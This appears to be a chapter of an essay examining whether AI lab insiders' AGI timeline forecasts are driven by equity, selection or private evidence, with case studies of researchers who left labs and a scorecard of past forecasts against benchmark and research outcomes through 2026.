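Andrej Karpathy left OpenAI in February 2024, Kokotajlo in April and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in May. In October or November 2025, all three spoke publicly about when AGI might arrive.

Kokotajlo said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Karpathy told Patel that AGI was about a decade away and, when asked what the bottlenecks were, answered "Actually making it work". FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, contrasted Karpathy's much longer timelines with the scenario's. Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person and then become superhuman was 5 to 20 years away, which puts its arrival between 2030 and 2045.

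Sutskever gave the widest range of the three, although he should have been better placed than someone in the governance division to know whether OpenAI's internal results in early 2024 pointed clearly to 2027. Those results must have been ambiguous, or 18 months of public news had outweighed them.

In July 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. That barely conflicts with Sutskever's late-2025 estimate of 5 to 20 years, so the two statements are weak evidence that his timeline lengthened after he left, as the pay explanation predicts. By late 2025 he had also founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence, which is betting on new research ideas, so he had a commercial reason to doubt that scaling was enough.

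Yann LeCun doubted language models before he left Meta, and he repeated his doubts at Davos in January 2026, soon after leaving. Like Sutskever, he left to build a company around his own approach. Jerry Tworek, who thought the industry was stuck refining one method, is a similar case. A lab that bets on one method will tend to lose the people who doubt it, so some former staff who expect AGI late left because of their doubts. Field and colleagues interviewed four former lab staff in 2025 and found mixed views, which also fits this explanation.

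Karpathy and Sutskever made their forecasts in late 2025, before progress sped up in 2026. Many of the people who agreed with them then have since changed their minds, so the forecasts may not reflect what either man thinks in December 2026.

### A new incentive after leaving

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

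Aschenbrenner had left his lab, but he now had a fund that also gained from early AGI forecasts. Such a forecast helps a fund manager attract clients and, if other investors believe him, raises the value of shares he already holds. A fund also loses money when it is wrong, which gives its manager a reason to check his reasoning. But that reason is weak, because shares in chip companies can rise sharply on demand for ordinary AI products even if AGI is 20 years away.

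Kannegieter thought Aschenbrenner relied too often on reassurance, such as the claim that insiders were optimistic about the shortage of training data. He argued that language models could not reason, and asked the labs to publish any secret breakthrough that would answer his objections. He doubted there was one, since OpenAI's chief technology officer had recently said its internal models were not far ahead of those available to the public.

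An early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had existed since November 2023, and the company released o1 three months after Aschenbrenner's essay. If he knew about it, part of his confidence came from private evidence that would soon become public. If he didn't, he was extrapolating from the same trends as everyone else, and his having worked at OpenAI gave his argument more authority than it deserved.

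### What giving up equity proves

Daniel Kokotajlo was one of two leavers who put money at risk. OpenAI's exit agreement at the time included a promise not to disparage the company, and staff who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused when he resigned, according to the biographical entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. Two months earlier he had written that he expected to need money within about three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%, so by his own forecast the loss would have hurt. His refusal is evidence of what he was willing to lose, whether or not OpenAI ever took the shares.

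Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, when his shares needed six months to vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios, as reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Anthropic had submitted a draft prospectus in June, so he gave up shares that he could expect to trade on a stock market soon. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that by the day of Anthropic's listing Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

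Jacob Coxon did three years of pretraining research at the two companies, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His resignation post claimed that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. This is a claim about his colleagues' fears, and it gives no probability or date for AGI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon, who had given up his shares, and Hubinger, who had kept his job, agreed in public about the danger, so shares alone don't explain that fear.

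Giving up equity is good evidence that a leaver is sincere, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a listener thinks a leaver's warning is equally likely to be sincere or promotional. A sincere leaver, like the anonymous employee in the earlier example, says AGI is coming soon with probability 0.80 if it is and 0.30 if it isn't. For a promotional leaver, like the lab leader, those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.80. A listener who started at 30% for AGI by 2030 should raise that to about 41% after hearing the warning.

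Now suppose sincere leavers are ten times as likely as insincere ones to give up their equity. If a leaver gives up his equity, the probability that he is sincere rises from 50% to 91%, and the listener's estimate for AGI rises from 41% to 50%. Certainty that he was sincere would raise the estimate only to 53%, because a sincere person can be wrong.

How much a leaver sacrifices also depends on what they believe about AI. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone by 2030 may care less about wealth in 2040, and so find the shares easier to give up. Someone who expects the labs to become extremely rich before then is giving up more. A public resignation also has rewards, such as attention. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

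### Ege Erdil and the founders of Mechanize

Few people have a forecast on record from before a lab hired them. Kokotajlo is one and Ege Erdil is another.

In 2025 Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which makes simulated workplaces and tests for training AI agents. The founders stood to gain if customers expected automation soon, yet they forecast later dates than many of their peers. Erdil's median forecast still put economic growth above 5% about 35 years away. Besiroglu was one of the few people whose forecasts did not move earlier in 2023 and 2024.

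Mechanize's founders had a commercial interest in customers believing that automation was valuable and achievable but still some way off, which is close to what the founders already believed. At launch, the company listed what current models couldn't do, such as working reliably or carrying out long plans, and offered to supply training that would fix this. A customer who thought existing methods would produce AGI in 18 months wouldn't need the product.

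In August 2026 Google was discussing a $1.5 billion deal to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire several of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). By 27 November Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo published that day, gave Erdil's median for full automation as 2040.

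Hassabis, the chair of Erdil's new employer, had said in October that AGI was two to three years away. Erdil's date for full automation is more than ten years later, though that may be a harder milestone than AGI. He evidently didn't need to predict an early date to get the job, and he had not adopted Hassabis's view after at most a few months at the lab.

His date may still have moved a long way since 2025. Full automation would presumably push growth well above 5%, so a 2040 median for automation suggests a much earlier median for 5% growth than the 2060 he implied then. But he had been at Google DeepMind for less than four months, METR's report on Anthropic came out during that time, and he may have changed his view while still at Mechanize.

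The conversation also shows how much comparing medians can exaggerate a disagreement. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI systems could, with roughly fixed computing power and data, keep improving AI research long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo gave this more than a 50% chance within about three years, and Erdil gave it 10 to 20%. They agreed that even Erdil's estimate called for a serious plan. A 20% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040 would mean that Erdil's estimate rises by an average of less than three percentage points a year in between.

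### The cases together

The dates below refer to different events, so each row is best read across. A dash means there is no dated forecast to compare.

| Person | Move | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Joined OpenAI, 2022 | AGI in 2029 | AGI in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI, April 2024 | AGI in 2027 | 2027 in January 2025; end of 2030 in January 2026; superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as of November 2026 |
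| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Left OpenAI by June 2024 | – | AGI as soon as 2027, as of June 2024 |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic, September 2026 | – | AI could kill everyone by 2030 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Left OpenAI, February 2024 | – | AGI in about a decade, as of October 2025 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Left OpenAI, May 2024 | Superintelligence possible this decade | 5 to 20 years, as of November 2025 |
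| Yann LeCun | Left Meta, late 2025 | Language models won't reach human level | The same, as of January 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Joined Google DeepMind, 2026 | Growth above 5% around 2060 | Full automation in 2040, as of November 2026 |

Nobody in the table clearly dropped an early AGI date after leaving a lab, as we would expect of people who gave one only because they were paid to. Selection is the explanation that best fits Kokotajlo's record until 2024, and his surprise in 2026 fits the private evidence explanation.

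The table's eight rows cover only seven people, so they are weak evidence. These people are also unusual, because they are known for co-founding a company, writing something widely read or resigning in public. Thousands of others have joined or left a lab without publicly saying when they expect AGI. In its August 2024 report on safety researchers leaving OpenAI, Fortune named 11 people who had left, and only Kokotajlo and Sutskever are in the table.

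Exit agreements may have discouraged skeptical former staff in particular from speaking out. Someone who had promised not to disparage OpenAI could safely say that AGI was coming in 2027, but calling the company's dates marketing would have been riskier and could have cost them millions of dollars.

People who leave also differ from those who stay. Someone who quits over safety probably expects dangerous AI soon, while someone who quits over research direction probably expects it later. Any difference between their forecasts and those of colleagues who stayed would reflect why they left as much as how leaving changed their views.

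### A better study

An independent group could survey everyone who receives a job offer from a frontier lab, before they decide whether to take it. It would ask each person for a median date for one precisely defined event, keep the answers from the employers, and pay for accurate forecasts on questions that resolve sooner. It would ask everyone again after three months, a year and two years, including those who declined the offer or had since left the lab.

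People who declined a lab's job offer are the natural comparison group for those who accepted, since the lab wanted to hire both. If the joiners already gave earlier dates for AGI when they received the offer, the difference is due to selection. If the two groups gave similar dates then and the joiners' dates later moved earlier, something about the job caused the change. Recording who had access to unreleased models would help separate the effect of private evidence from that of workplace culture.

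The study would need about 140 joiners and 140 decliners to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-year difference between the groups in how much their forecast AGI dates changed. This assumes that each person's change typically differs from the average by about six years. A company growing as fast as OpenAI makes far more offers than the study would need.

Anthropic's listing offers a way to test whether owning shares affects staff forecasts. The 180-day limit on most shareholders' sales ends in mid-May 2027, when many employees will be able to sell freely. If those who sell most of their shares then give later dates for AGI than they did in April, while colleagues who keep theirs don't, the shares were probably affecting their forecasts. Staff who expect a slowdown would also be keener to sell, so researchers would have to survey them before they decided whether to do so.

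Studying people who lost their jobs because a lab closed their whole team would solve the last problem. They didn't leave out of doubt or alarm, so any change in their AGI forecasts over the following year would have much less to do with why they left.

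## Whose forecasts have come closer so far

A survey of people with job offers would take years to show whether insiders are biased or better informed. Checking forecasts whose dates have already passed is quicker but rougher.

If money or office culture merely leads insiders to forecast earlier dates, events should keep arriving after those dates. If insiders have better evidence, events should arrive close to their dates and ahead of the dates outsiders gave. An unbiased forecaster's median is too early about half the time, so one forecast that proves too early is little evidence of bias. But if nine or more of ten events arrived after a group's median dates, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because an unbiased group would see that many late arrivals only about 1% of the time.

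Most predicted dates for AGI are still in the future, so only shorter-range forecasts can be tested. Even these are hard to compare evenly, because outsiders on forecasting panels gave numbers, while lab leaders mostly made remarks on stage without probabilities. Ordinary lab staff have published hardly any forecasts whose dates have passed, so the insiders' record comes mostly from their leaders.

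### Outsiders on mathematics

Murphy and colleagues reported that in 2025 the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. The benchmark's problems resemble those a mathematics PhD student might spend several days solving. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems.

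These scores are not exactly comparable. Murphy and colleagues used the easier Tiers 1–3 when they counted the experts who expected AI to saturate the benchmark. Epoch AI also corrected the problem set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. But a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems should score at least 75% on the easier ones, so AI probably passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 about four years early. The 23% of experts who had expected at least 90% by 2030 came closer.

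The panel's forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems also looks too slow. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. If the 20% chance built up at a steady rate, the implied chance by the end of 2026 was about 5%.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented an internal system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving each Millennium Prize problem, called the problem "apparently" settled in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026).

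In early October mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed on 6 October that the computer-checked Lean version did not match OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, but Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution. OpenAI's construction lets an outside force push the fluid. The official problem statement allows this, but OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

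The evidence is better for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are spread. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found a proof with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, though no person has read all of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance".

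Clay's rules require that a solution be in print for two years and generally accepted by mathematicians, so nobody can win a prize for these results before late 2028. But LEAP's experts forecast whether AI would solve a problem or substantially help to solve one. On any ordinary reading, that has probably happened, about a year after they answered.

It is too early to judge one outsider's forecast. OpenAI asked five physicists to review a proof, and on 10 November they declared that it settled the first half of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, guessed that the other half is "pretty far off", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

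### Outsiders on software

Outsiders underestimated AI before LEAP existed. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, both experts and superforecasters underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Superforecasters were further off, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

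LEAP's panellists again underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

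That 33% was five problems out of 15. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had solved one problem each and three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the total by only two. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more in a set of 15 about one time in 20, and testing several models made it more likely that one of them would. The experts expected slower progress than occurred, but a five-year miss overstates their error.

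METR's time horizons provide another test of outsiders' forecasts. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

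The experts had forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, a doubling about every seven months, which was in effect a return to the slower growth of earlier years. AI Futures Project had estimated in April that the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, which would give between 5.4 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

METR's caveats limit how much anyone can conclude from this. In March it corrected its modelling, which cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours at 50% success.

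Respondents to the survey of 2025 progress that Epoch AI analysed, who were mostly junior AI professionals, did better. Their median date for HLMI was 2030, much closer to the labs' dates than to the surveyed field's.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 81% |
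| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |

According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* and its later grading of the results, the forecasters were too high on one benchmark, too low on two and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. Their errors went both ways, so people can expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 without overestimating everything else.

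LEAP's four misses were all in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be because they all concern the same burst of progress between late 2025 and late 2026. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, they would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent misses under the formula for correlated opinions.

### What lab leaders predicted about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI could be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction.

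Amodei was therefore wrong about the date even at Anthropic, which should have been one of the easiest places to be right. He was much less wrong about the direction. The share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits until February 2025, and anyone extrapolating from that would have missed by far more.

Outside the labs, software output has not grown in proportion to code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. A commenter on a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa about Anthropic's code output suggested one explanation. If programmers used to spend half their time on other work, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their output.

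Amodei's bolder claim at Davos was that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, a period that ends in January 2027. Infobae reported that Anthropic's staff told METR their research advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant, with little fully autonomous work so far. Research is harder to automate than routine engineering, so AI may yet do most of the work of some engineers by then, but it looks very unlikely to do all of it.

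Anthropic as a company also predicted that powerful AI, in roughly Amodei's sense, would arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to make the prediction precise enough to test and put its chance at about 6%, though he gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. With weeks or months to go, his low estimate looks right. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

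Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. He was probably sincere, since a leader gains little by saying this. But he had published no number to compare with the outcome, and Meta's agents may have lagged behind those of its rivals.

### AI 2027 after 20 months

*AI 2027* is the most detailed forecast by a group that a former insider, Daniel Kokotajlo, leads. Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's overall timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo had a median of 2027 while he still worked at OpenAI, so the scenario is close to an insider's numerical forecast.

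The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in early 2026 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it calculated a pace, where 1 means that reality was moving as fast as the scenario. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13, or a pace of about 0.2.

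| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The writers gave each category equal weight because nearly half of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. Another way of averaging would have given 75%. They judged most of their descriptive predictions, such as that agents would be unreliable and few people would use them, to be on pace.

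The gap has since narrowed. A note added to the grading in July 2026 put the pace of real progress at about 75% of the scenario's speed, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. If reality always moved at 65% of the scenario's speed, its AI systems would go from automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of over the course of 2027.

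The time horizon is harder to grade. At the end of 2025, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory in their published chart, which contained an error. The central trajectory steepens and reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. To get there from 3 hours in May, the horizon would have to double roughly every six weeks, and METR's current tasks could not measure a horizon that long. Naam, using OpenAI's and Google's data on real work, thinks the scenario was far too fast.

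On one measure, *AI 2027* has turned out too slow. The 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic came five months earlier than in the scenario. AI systems may have become useful to researchers at a lower level of ability than *AI 2027* assumed, or METR's estimate may be too high.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay is the other long forecast by a former insider. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade. The essay's central claim, AGI by 2027, can't be graded yet.

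### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI is the only lab that has announced meeting a dated goal on the way to automated research. Its target for an automated research intern was September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had one.

It disclosed that over half of successful tasks needed human intervention, but that figure covers only tasks of four to eight hours. Its definition of an intern includes work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Longer tasks presumably needed more help.

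The number of interventions doesn't settle the matter, because the disclosed share doesn't show whether a researcher was answering a question, making an occasional correction or rescuing the agent from a basic mistake. A human intern also asks questions, and one who needed a single correction in an eight-hour day would be doing well.

OpenAI also chose the goal, the date and the measurements, and had much to lose by announcing failure. Suppose it would declare success with probability 0.9 if it had a real intern and 0.5 if it had only a very good tool. The announcement is then 1.8 times as likely if the intern is real, so a listener who thought that 50% likely should raise her estimate to 64%. Results from an outside group that ran the same agents on tasks it chose itself could change her estimate much more.

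### Skilled outsiders on the pace of research

METR's researchers and Greenblatt have skills similar to those of lab staff. They test frontier models, use AI to write code and know many people at the labs, but they don't work at one. If being a capable practitioner were enough to lead someone to the labs' view, they should hold it too.

In 2026, neither METR's team nor Greenblatt had expected Anthropic to speed up as much as METR then found. thezvi points out that Anthropic had claimed a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published its estimate of roughly two times. Anthropic's public claim was closer to that estimate than the forecasts of careful outsiders were, though it was also too low.

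The size of the outsiders' error depends on an uncertain number. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. If the true figure is 1.4, Greenblatt's upper bound of 1.3 was 0.1 too low.

Greenblatt has so far been right to doubt Anthropic's early-2027 date, but he was probably wrong about its acceleration. He thought AGI was further away than the labs claimed, and he underestimated how fast they were moving towards it.

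### From benchmarks to AGI

A group that was right about 2026 benchmarks may still be wrong about AGI. The clearest example is the AI Futures Project, where three people use the same model and data. In August 2026 they gave these dates for an automated coder, which could replace a lab's software engineers.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
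| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their medians are about two years apart, but their 90th-percentile dates are 40 years apart. No benchmark result from 2026 could have shown who was right, because they disagree mainly about what happens after the period the benchmarks cover. Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he requires from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

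By a rough calculation, the outsiders' error on time horizons has little effect on their AGI dates. If an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, getting there from 1.5 hours in April 2026 takes about 10.4 doublings. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2032 at the seven-month doubling time implied by the LEAP experts' forecast, and in late 2029 at a four-month doubling time.

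Correcting that error would bring the experts' date forward by less than three years, but their median date for AGI was about 20 years later than the one Hassabis gave in January. Most of the disagreement must have other sources, such as how well performance on tidy tasks carries over to messy jobs, or how quickly AI would spread from coding to all other office work. None of the forecasts that have come due tested these.

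Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey has the same limit. Respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did. Their predictions were closer on hacking and computer use and further off on fixing software bugs. But someone who expected HLMI in 2045 could also have predicted 40% on FrontierMath and been just as accurate.

Jack Clark's forecast will be a more direct test because it includes a probability. He gave a 30% chance that AI will build its successor without people by the end of 2027. Suppose an outsider gives 2%, and a listener trusts the two equally. If this doesn't happen by then, the outsider's forecast will have been 1.4 times as good as Clark's (0.98 divided by 0.70), and the listener's trust in the outsider should rise only from 50% to 58%. If it does happen, Clark's forecast will have been 15 times as good, and the listener's trust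 in Clark should rise to 94%.
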